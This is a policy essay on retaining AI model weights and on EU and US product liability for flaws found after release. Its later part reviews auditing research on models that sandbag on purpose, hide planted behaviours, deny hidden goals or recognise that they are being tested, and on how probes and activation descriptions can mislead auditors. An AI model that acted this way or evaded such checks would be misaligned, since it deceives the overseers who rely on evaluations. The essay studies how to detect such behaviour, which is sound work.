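| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
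| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| EU code of practice | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after release |
| EU code of practice | Records of serious incidents | At least 5 years |

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also calls for evaluations that other researchers can reproduce. One way to show that an evaluation is reproducible is to give the EU's AI Office the test data, code and elicitation methods. An inspector in 2034 could then know exactly how a developer tested a model in 2026 but have no model on which to repeat the test. Six months of logs would not help much either, because a new tool may take years to arrive. The simplest reform would be to extend the Code's ten-year retention period to the weights and the software and prompts that go with them.

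### Whether to destroy a dangerous model

The best objection to retention is that some models may be too dangerous to keep. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines that Anthropic discovers, after deploying a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would have to shut it down quickly. Häggström argues that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. He thinks Anthropic should in that case break its promise to keep the weights, and that it should not have made the promise because such a case is plausible enough.

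Inspectors would most want the weights in a case like his example, where a model passed its tests and later turned out to be dangerous. If the developer destroys them, nobody can work out why the tests missed the danger or check whether the new finding is correct.

Rough numbers show how much depends on the danger. Let *V* be the value of being able to inspect the model later, *t* the chance that somebody steals the archived copy, and *L* the harm a thief would do with it. Keeping the copy pays if

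*V* > *t* × *L*.

If *V* is $50 million and *L* is $100 million, the developer should keep the model unless the chance of theft is above 50%. If *L* is $100 billion, the chance has to be below 0.05%. Few companies could honestly promise that, particularly if Westover is right that their security cannot keep out nation states. Häggström's argument therefore holds only for the most dangerous models.

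Only the theft risk that an archive adds counts against keeping it. While a model is in service, its weights are on many networked machines, so one more encrypted copy in a vault adds little risk. After the model is retired, the archive may be the only copy left, in which case destroying it removes the risk. But if a thief already has the weights, destroying the archive only prevents defenders from studying what the thief can do with them.

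A reader commenting on Häggström's post suggests moving the weights to a secure site with no network connection, where safety researchers could study them until a fixed deletion date. This removes much of the danger, because the model cannot act while nobody is running it and a related model cannot reach it over a network. An employee could still steal the weights, and some of the danger returns whenever researchers load them.

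The deletion date is harder to get right. Theft is usually most harmful in the first years, when few other models have the same ability. By the deletion date, freely available models may have caught up, so deletion would prevent little harm. The inspection tools will also have improved, making the stored copy more useful. A fixed date makes more sense for abilities that remain dangerous however many models have them, such as designing a weapon that has no defence. Even then, a review on that date would be better than automatic deletion.

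*Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling. It considers the counterargument that an unbreakable promise would help humans make deals with AIs whose goals differ from theirs, but doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. A promise with safety exceptions would be more credible. The essay also doubts that storage benefits the models themselves, and compares it to preserving a person's DNA after death.

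The developer alone should not decide when an exception applies, because a company that expects to be sued could declare its model too dangerous to keep and destroy the best evidence against itself. A regulator could instead require an independent evaluator to reproduce the danger first. Researchers would then have a few weeks to study the model on isolated machines before the developer destroyed every copy.

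Developers who delete a model's weights should first save their transcripts and recordings of the model's internal activity on a large set of inputs. Researchers could later use better interpretability tools to learn more from those recordings, but they could not try new prompts. That loss would be permanent, but it would be worth accepting if keeping the weights posed a serious chance of catastrophe.

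### Private conversations and orders to delete

Usage logs contain people's medical worries, business secrets and other information they did not expect a company to keep for ten years. In May 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that the order, which lasted several months, conflicted with its promises to users.

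Keeping a random 1% of messages, instead of all of them, is ample for checking that a stored model matches the deployed one, but poor for tracing rare harm. In the earlier example, the flaw in the clinics' model delayed 40 emergencies a year among 20 million messages, and a 1% sample has only a 33% chance of including any of them. The clinics would do better to keep every message that turned out to concern an emergency and a small random sample of the rest. Most of the emergency messages belong in patients' medical records anyway.

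European data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, with exceptions for data they must keep by law or need for legal claims. A statutory duty to retain specified logs would therefore give companies a stronger legal basis for keeping them than a voluntary promise would. Lawmakers could also limit who may read the logs and for what purpose.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Such orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used. Keeping a sealed copy that only inspectors could open would mostly serve the same purpose, because the company could not sell or run the model.

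The compromise fails if the weights themselves contain the private data, which may be the case if a tester can extract names and addresses from the model. Keeping a sealed copy would then continue the violation that the court meant to end. The people in the data have the stronger claim here, unless they need the model as evidence for their own lawsuit. The court could let evaluators inspect the model before it is deleted.

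### When the developer goes out of business

Anthropic's promise lasts for the lifetime of the company. That is more than most developers have offered, but such a promise ends when outsiders may need the files most. If a developer failed because of a serious flaw in its model, the people it harmed would be seeking evidence when nobody was paying to store it. The weights might also be among the few assets that creditors could sell, and a buyer might not protect them well or feel bound by the seller's promise.

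Escrow solves this if the developer pays in advance. Spread evenly, the thirty-year estimate comes to $333 a year, so a deposit of about $11,000 earning 3% above inflation would cover storing one model indefinitely. Security would cost extra, but a keeper could spread that cost over many models. The agreement should let the regulator take over the developer's part of the key if the developer goes bankrupt, and require any buyer of the weights to honour the same conditions. The keeper could fail too, so a public archive would be the safest choice for models that many people had used.

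## The case for liability for flaws found after release

Suppose evaluators run the archived model and confirm that a hidden phrase delayed the daughter's treatment. Withdrawing the certificate would not pay for her care, but liability law can make the developer pay. It lets the developer release a model based on today's tests and charges the developer later for harm from flaws those tests missed, so nobody has to decide beforehand how good the tests are.

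Critics call this retroactive liability, a phrase that covers three things. Suppose a developer released a model in 2027 and a new tool exposed a flaw in 2031. If lawmakers then make developers pay for harm from models already on the market, they attach a new penalty to old conduct. If the law in 2027 already made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, a court that awards damages in 2031 is applying an old rule to a newly discovered defect. The developer may also have a duty to warn customers or repair the model, but that duty concerns its conduct after the discovery.

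Only the new law is strictly retroactive, and constitutional limits apply mainly to it. The complaint of unfairness also applies to old rules, because the developer may have to pay for a flaw nobody could have found in 2027.

### What the European directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither set of rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

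Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. An update that amounts to a "substantial modification" can bring an old model under the new rules, because the directive treats the modified model as a new product.

Liability under the directive is strict, meaning that the manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the developer's servers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The release of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. But the developer of the clinics' model could be liable if a new tool showed that the model ranks emergencies as routine and this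 had harmed a patient.

Under the preamble to the European Union's product liability directive, a court that has found one item defective can treat others from the same production series as defective too. Copies of a model are identical, so one successful claim could help everyone else the flaw injured. A court should take a regulator's recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product is defective. A certificate gives the developer little protection, because compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

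Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private data or to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The daughter could claim, but the clinics could not recover the cost of replacing the model.

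### Proving a defect that only a new tool can see

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Few families could do that for a model with billions of weights, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once the family has shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the model failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

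If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the family has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. They do not have to explain the AI's inner workings, and the developer can try to rebut every presumption. A new inspection tool could therefore help a claimant before it is reliable enough to justify withdrawing a certificate. Its result might make the claim plausible, and the developer's own records might supply the remaining evidence.

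In DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), Germany's chambers of commerce object that such disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure. They expect that companies will prepare costly documentation to guard against fishing expeditions. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but a developer can't know in advance what a court will consider proportionate.

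Claimants may be unable to get the evidence they need, because the directive's duty to disclose covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. A developer that deleted the old weights before anyone sued cannot hand them over, and the directive does not explicitly count the deletion as a refusal to disclose. A legal duty to keep the weights would solve this problem.

### Knowledge that arrives while the developer is in control

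Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer cannot use the defence just because its staff had not heard of a published tool.

The test under the 1985 rules was what people could have discovered when the product went into circulation. The new text adds the words "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a hosted model, that probably means until the developer retires it.

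The word "or" is ambiguous. A developer could argue that it has to prove ignorance at only one of the two times, and it would choose the day of release. The preamble does not settle the matter, because one passage repeats both times with the same "or" and another mentions only the period of control. The second passage supports a stricter reading, on which the defence fails if the flaw became discoverable while the developer still controlled the model. This reading also gives the added words a purpose, since a developer could already rely on ignorance at release under the old rules.

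Imagine that the clinics' model came onto the market in January 2027, that researchers published the tool in 2029, and that the developer kept the model in service until 2032. On the stricter reading, the defence would work like this:

| When the flaw injures someone | Hosted model | Downloaded model that the developer can no longer update |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, before the tool exists | Unclear | Defence succeeds |
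| 2030, after publication of the tool | Defence fails | Defence succeeds |

Whether the defence covers the 2028 injury is unclear because the period of control lasts until 2032. Under a literal reading of the directive, a tool from 2029 would defeat the defence for an injury that nobody could have prevented in 2028. A court might well consider only what people could have discovered before the injury, but the directive's text does not include that limit.

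It is also uncertain when a developer loses control of a downloaded model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and the directive defines control by the ability to supply an update, not to install it. But under the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if the owner failed to install one that was available. A court could use that passage to find that control over a copy ends when its owner can ignore the developer.

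The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will not cover some open-weight models. If a company builds such a model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and puts it on the market also becomes liable as a manufacturer.

These rules are partly fair, because a developer that can still act on new knowledge has less excuse for ignoring it. But they favour the wrong kind of release, since the defence is weakest for a hosted model, which the developer can correct or switch off, and strongest for copies that nobody can recall.

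### When claims expire

The family has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A better inspection tool can start this period by revealing a defect that the family may have had no way to know about before.

Under a separate time limit, any claim not yet taken to court expires ten years after the model comes onto the market. The limit extends to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, but not if only the flaw is. If a model released in 2027 causes an obvious injury in 2030, and the tool that reveals the flaw behind it arrives in 2038, it is too late to sue. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years, though a substantial modification does.

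The preamble justifies the ten-year limit on claims by noting that products age and safety standards rise with science. That makes sense for a machine that wears out, but stored weights do not. An inspection tool may take more than ten years to develop, so the limit can bar a claim even though the evidence has not deteriorated.

### Countries that have adopted the directive, and countries that have not

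EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress.

Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

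Countries may also limit or exclude the development risk defence. Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hungary limits it for medicines, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A country that wants a new exception must confine it to particular kinds of product, justify it in the public interest and normally wait up to six months for the European Commission's opinion. A country could use this procedure to remove the defence for AI that triages emergency patients, for example.

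Court decisions will matter as much as the national laws. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effect on apps and updates to become clear only with the first judgments.

After the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one in October 2026. One of them compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive already treats AI much like a charger, but she also wants liability to cover testing and development. That would extend the directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, traces the renewed interest partly to incidents with AI agents, including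 some during testing. Opponents answer that the AI Act is enough and that parts of it are not yet in force.

### How American courts treat unknowable dangers

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court barred asbestos manufacturers from using state-of-the-art evidence, meaning evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the asbestos. The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of liability through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier. It also noted that an industry's spending on safety research helps determine what scientists know.

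The same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth. It held that a drug company had to warn only of dangers it knew or could have known about, but that the company had to prove it could not have known. Massachusetts abandoned a rule like *Beshada*'s in 1998, in a case about silicone breast implants. Courts in most states now ask what the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, although Hawaii's highest court sided with *Beshada* in 1987.

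*Beshada*'s point about research applies strongly to AI because the companies that build the leading models also employ many of the researchers who develop inspection tools. If those companies never pay for flaws that were undiscoverable at release, they have less reason to develop tools that could find such flaws.

American law can also impose duties after a sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of the law, a seller should warn customers about a danger it learns of later if a reasonable seller would. The duty depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, whether they already know of the danger, and whether they could act on the warning. A company that hosts a model can show every user a notice, but the publisher of an open-weight model may not know who has copies.

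The duty to recall is much narrower. A seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily can be liable for handling it carelessly. Neither duty helps a person who was hurt before anyone could have discovered the flaw.

Many states also have statutes of repose, which work like Europe's expiry period. Indiana generally allows 10 years from delivery, and Texas 15 years from the sale. A 1994 federal law protects makers of small aircraft after 18 years, but not if they knowingly concealed relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration. AI legislation could copy that exception, so that a developer could not escape liability by hiding a test result until the time ran out.

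### Whether Congress could pass a law for old models

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment but allows some retroactive civil liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay for black lung disease in miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court found this a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work. It was reluctant to rely on deterrence or blame, because a new law cannot deter past conduct and the companies might not have known of the danger.

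*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows that retroactive liability has constitutional limits. A 1992 law had required Eastern, which left coal mining in 1965, to help pay for retired miners' health care, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement by five votes to four. Four of the five considered it an unconstitutional taking of property, because the burden was severe, unforeseeable and out of proportion to Eastern's past conduct. The fifth, Justice Kennedy, rejected that reasoning and relied on due process, so the case provides no single test.

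A law that spread the cost of injuries among developers still earning money from the models involved would probably resemble the law in *Turner Elkhorn*, while one that sent an enormous bill to a company that had left the business long ago would be closer to the law in *Eastern*. Congress may have to consider the difference soon. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Criminal liability could apply only to future conduct.

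### What a developer would expect to pay

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of liability rule matters. A model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $400 million in harm, so the expected harm is $40 million. Of the flaws that get through, 20% do so because the developer skipped a test that a reasonable developer would have run, 30% because the developer used ordinary tests when better ones existed, and 50% because no tool available at the time could find them. Victims trace only a quarter of the flaws of each kind before their claims expire.

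Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability with the development risk defence, it also pays for flaws that the best tools available at release could have found. Without the defence, it pays for all flaws.

| Rule | Share of flaws covered | Developer's expected payment | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 20% | $2 million | $38 million |
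| Strict liability with the defence | 50% | $5 million | $35 million |
| Strict liability without the defence | 100% | $10 million | $30 million |

In general, the expected payment is *p* × *q* × *t* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a flaw, *q* is the share of flaws the rule covers, *t* is the share that victims trace in time, and *L* is the harm.

If better records raised the share traced from 25% to 50%, the developer would pay $10 million even with the defence, the same amount as if lawmakers had abolished the defence without improving the records. Abolishing the defence would probably add less than the table suggests, because flaws that no tool could find at release are also the hardest to trace later.

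The same numbers show the limits of deterrence. Suppose a $4 million research project would produce a tool that finds half of the flaws nobody can now find, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence, or with the defence, the developer saves nothing by funding the project, because it would not have paid for those flaws anyway. Without the defence it saves $2.5 million, still less than the project's cost. The developer would have enough reason to fund the project only if victims traced at least 40% of flaws.

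### Who should bear a loss that nobody could prevent

Liability can compensate the people a flaw harms, even if it does not prevent the flaw. The clinics' patients did not choose the model and could not inspect it. The developer earned money from it and can recover the cost of claims through its prices. If the law excuses the developer because nobody could have known about the flaw, the daughter bears the loss, even though she could not have known either.

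The developer can reply that it met every standard of its time and priced the model accordingly. It can raise the price of future models, but it can't charge past customers more. This is a good argument against a new law that applies retroactively to models already released. The argument is weaker if strict liability was already in force at release, because the developer knew it was accepting an uncertain risk, even if it could not identify the flaw.

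An insurer might not accept that risk. If 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If every clinic uses the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

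Late discovery of flaws makes liability harder to insure. An insurer that sets a premium in 2027 may face claims ten years later, based on a tool it didn't know about when it set the premium. It can cover only claims made during the policy year, but then the developer may lose its cover as soon as a tool exposes a flaw. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The EU's Product Liability Directive requires the European Commission to report by December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

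A large latent hazard may also bankrupt a developer. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the *Beshada* decision, though the decision was not the main cause, since the company faced about 16,000 asbestos claims across the country. The trust that took over the claims has for years paid only a small fraction of their agreed value.

Insolvency weakens deterrence too. If a developer has $2 billion in assets and no insurance, a flaw that does $100 billion of harm costs it no more than one that does $2 billion. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for waiting when a release could cause a catastrophe. The directive allows, but does not require, countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Compulsory insurance or an industry fund would help more, because the money would be in place before the harm occurred.

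### The incentive not to look

Liability can also discourage a developer from inspecting its own models. In the same example without the defence, the model is in use and half of any harm has already happened. A new tool would certainly reveal any flaw, and the developer would then announce it and correct the model.

If the developer does not look for a flaw, it expects to pay $10 million, as before. If it looks and finds one, it prevents the remaining harm, but everyone already injured can now prove a claim. Given a 10% chance of a flaw that has already done $200 million of harm, a developer that looks expects to pay $20 million. Looking prevents $20 million of expected harm to other people but costs the developer an extra $10 million, plus the cost of the test.

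Under these assumptions, inspecting a model saves the developer money only if the share of harm already done is smaller than the share of flaws that victims would trace without an inspection. The developer will therefore be more willing to inspect new models than old ones, since more of the harm from old models has already been done.

The development risk defence changes this incentive. Once someone else has published a tool, the developer of a hosted model gains no legal advantage by refusing to use it, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw. But while no such tool exists, the defence protects the developer completely, so the developer has a reason not to build one. If the developer builds a tool and keeps it secret, courts would have to decide whether one company's private knowledge counts, since the directive refers to accessible knowledge. A developer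 whose own files described the flaw would have trouble convincing a judge that nobody could have discovered it.

Lawmakers could reward a developer that promptly reports its own flaw by reducing the damages it owes for earlier harm. In the example, a 50% reduction would only make looking for flaws cost the same as not looking, so the reduction would have to be larger. Victims should still receive full compensation, and an industry fund could pay the difference.

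American evidence law contains a more modest version of the idea. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Courts usually do not extend this protection to the test that revealed the problem. It would be simpler to let outsiders inspect the model, because an independent evaluator with access to the archived weights does not share the developer's reason to avoid finding flaws.

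### Caps for certified models

Some American proposals would protect developers in return for certification or disclosure. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified the model. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the same year, would protect developers from some claims over errors when professionals use their models, if the developers publish specified information. Developers would have to update that information within 30 days of discovering a significant new kind of failure.

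These proposals offer immunity or a defence. A cap would instead leave the developer liable up to a fixed amount, which makes the risk easier to insure. American nuclear power has worked this way since 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if damages from an accident exceed it. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at about that amount.

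The EU has moved in the opposite direction. Under the 1985 rules, a country could cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, a description that fits copies of an AI model exactly. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive forbids such caps, and DIHK's *Product liability extended* tells German businesses to expect more lawsuits and unlimited liability.

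A liability cap for certified models would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would protect them most when the certificate was most badly wrong. In the worked example without the defence, a $100 million cap would reduce the developer's expected payment from $10 million to $2.5 million, less than it would expect to pay with the defence and no cap.

Lawmakers who want a cap on liability should therefore attach conditions. The developer would have to keep the weights and report any finding that undermines the certificate, and an industry fund would pay for harm above the cap. The cap would cover only harm from before a validated tool exposed the flaw. After that, the developer would have strong reasons both to correct the model quickly and to dispute the tool's validity.

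## How often better tools change a finding about an AI model

Expiry dates, archives and liability for undiscoverable flaws are justified only if better tools fairly often change the finding on an unchanged model. Auditing games come closest to measuring this directly. In these experiments, one team plants hidden behaviour in models and another tries to find it. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on a game in which auditors examined the same five models twice, with stronger tools the second time.

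### Five models examined twice

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared the five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three were sound. To confuse the auditors, the red team gave three of the five odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read test transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. They classified one model correctly. They flagged all three sound models, each with more than 90% confidence, and the only model they called fit to deploy, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

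They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, but weren't told how they had done so far. Their main method was to train a copy of a model on one correct solution to a test question and see whether its score jumped. This time they got two models right, still fewer than guessing by coin toss would get on average. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if that confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a sound model.

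| Model | Truth | Without retraining | With retraining | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% | Still wrong |
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% | Corrected |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% | Corrected |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% | Correct verdict lost |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% | Still wrong |

The second examination changed three of the five verdicts, and one of those changes was a mistake. The count could easily have been different, because Maple and Oak both finished just under the 50% threshold, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to suit the scoring rules.

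The auditors misjudged Oak because they ran out of time. Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and they did not manage to set up the retraining test for those. They retrained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking and concluded that it was probably sound. When researchers ran the missing test after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Sandbagging had lowered its score by only 13 points, so the test would have caught Oak but exaggerated how much it was holding back. Sound models sometimes improved after retraining too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, which is why the auditors continued to suspect it.

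The auditors also had good evidence about Cedar from the start. Their probes showed strong signs of deception in Cedar on many tests, but the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough. A better tool can therefore leave a verdict unchanged because nobody yet knows how far to trust the tool.

Once everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried further methods, such as adding random noise to the weights, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence, because auditors with limited time can try only a few methods and settings, whereas researchers who know the answers can keep adjusting a method until it gives the right ones. A method that guesses at random has a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five models correctly, so anyone who tries 22 such methods has an even chance of finding one that does.

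The same caution applies to later tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, 33.0% of answers from the game's two sandbaggers described something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% from similar models that did not sandbag. The difference is a real signal, and none of the original methods had reliably identified the two sandbaggers. But Shenoy and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging, and the 15.8% were false alarms.

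Asking a model directly is not reliable either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, from which the red team had made both sandbaggers, wrongly confessed on three of the questions.

### Fifty-six models with known flaws

Five models are too few to compare tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model, first through ordinary conversation alone and then with one extra tool at a time. It then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each investigation 16 times.

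| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool was a black-box one, and some tools made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents may neglect a tool, fail to pick out the useful part of its output, or see the right evidence without drawing the right conclusion. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped little on models that had learned from examples and had been trained more strongly against confessing.

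A new tool can also miss behaviours that older tools revealed. With the conversation summaries, the agent discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it found another behaviour, which concerned animal welfare, in only 37 attempts, down from 60. A regulator that replaced conversation with summaries would therefore miss some flaws it used to catch, so a certificate renewal should add the new tool to the old ones.

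Later work on the same models shows how quickly a tool's ranking can change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved steering method. On the half of the benchmark that its developers tested, the agent's success rate was 83% to 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool. The original tool had hindered the agent, but the improved one was about as good as the best black-box tool on those models. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on had a more modest result, scoring 59% across all 56 models against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison, although Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58% for their own best tool.

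Probes have improved as well. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on models that deny having a hidden goal. An earlier study from the same year had found probes ineffective in this setting. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The new probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Regulators should therefore date their judgments about tools as carefully as those about models.

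AuditBench cannot measure how many reversals would be wrong, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. If an agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour of a model that had none, all ten would be wrong, and AuditBench does not test for this kind of error.

The benchmark's labels may also need checking, because if a model barely shows the behaviour in its label, a tool that finds nothing may be correct. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven of the benchmark's smaller models, chosen for how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour before any further training.

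Kane and colleagues were testing a more careful form of the retraining used in the sandbagging game. They retrain only a small share of a model's adjustable numbers, usually 3% to 25%, on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns quickly from these examples, while one that lacks it learns little. If they retrain all the numbers, both kinds of model learn and the difference disappears. The method helps an auditor tell whether extra training revealed an ability or taught it, but the auditor still has to suspect the behaviour before testing for it.

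They also tried the method on flaws that nobody had planted. Ordinary test prompts gave no sign that the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would pretend to have run computer code. When Kane and colleagues retrained 5% of the model's adjustable numbers, its score for this behaviour reached 64% of what full retraining produced. The figure was 0% for two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Such a reversal matters to a regulator because a pass on the ordinary prompts would have been wrong about a model people use. But an earlier large search had already found prompts that trigger the pretence, so Kane and colleagues knew what behaviour to look for.

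### Turning internal activity into sentences

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers called an activation. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in English. A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both made from copies of the model under inspection. The first reads an activation *h* and writes a short description *z*. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training adjusts both modules to minimise the average squared error,

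‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the second module can't restore it, so the first module learns to include it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the descriptions do no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

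The researchers used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found unspoken evaluation awareness. The model's activations indicated that it thought some conversations were tests. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked the finding indirectly, by testing whether the signal behaved as it should. It appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

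If a regulator learns that a certified model recognised its tests, the clean result becomes weaker evidence for the certificate, but this doesn't show that the model has a flaw. The regulator should ask for more realistic tests before drawing conclusions about the model's safety.

The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if the descriptions of neighbouring words repeat it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which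 they could inspect directly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. For example, if the first module wrote "safe" in place of "dangerous" and the second module switched the words back, the score would stay the same but every human reader would be misled. The paper also tests how much a reader learns from the descriptions. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar but false ones. With the descriptions, the judge got 12% of the way from guessing to a perfect score for one model and about 25% for another, compared with at least 92% with the transcript.

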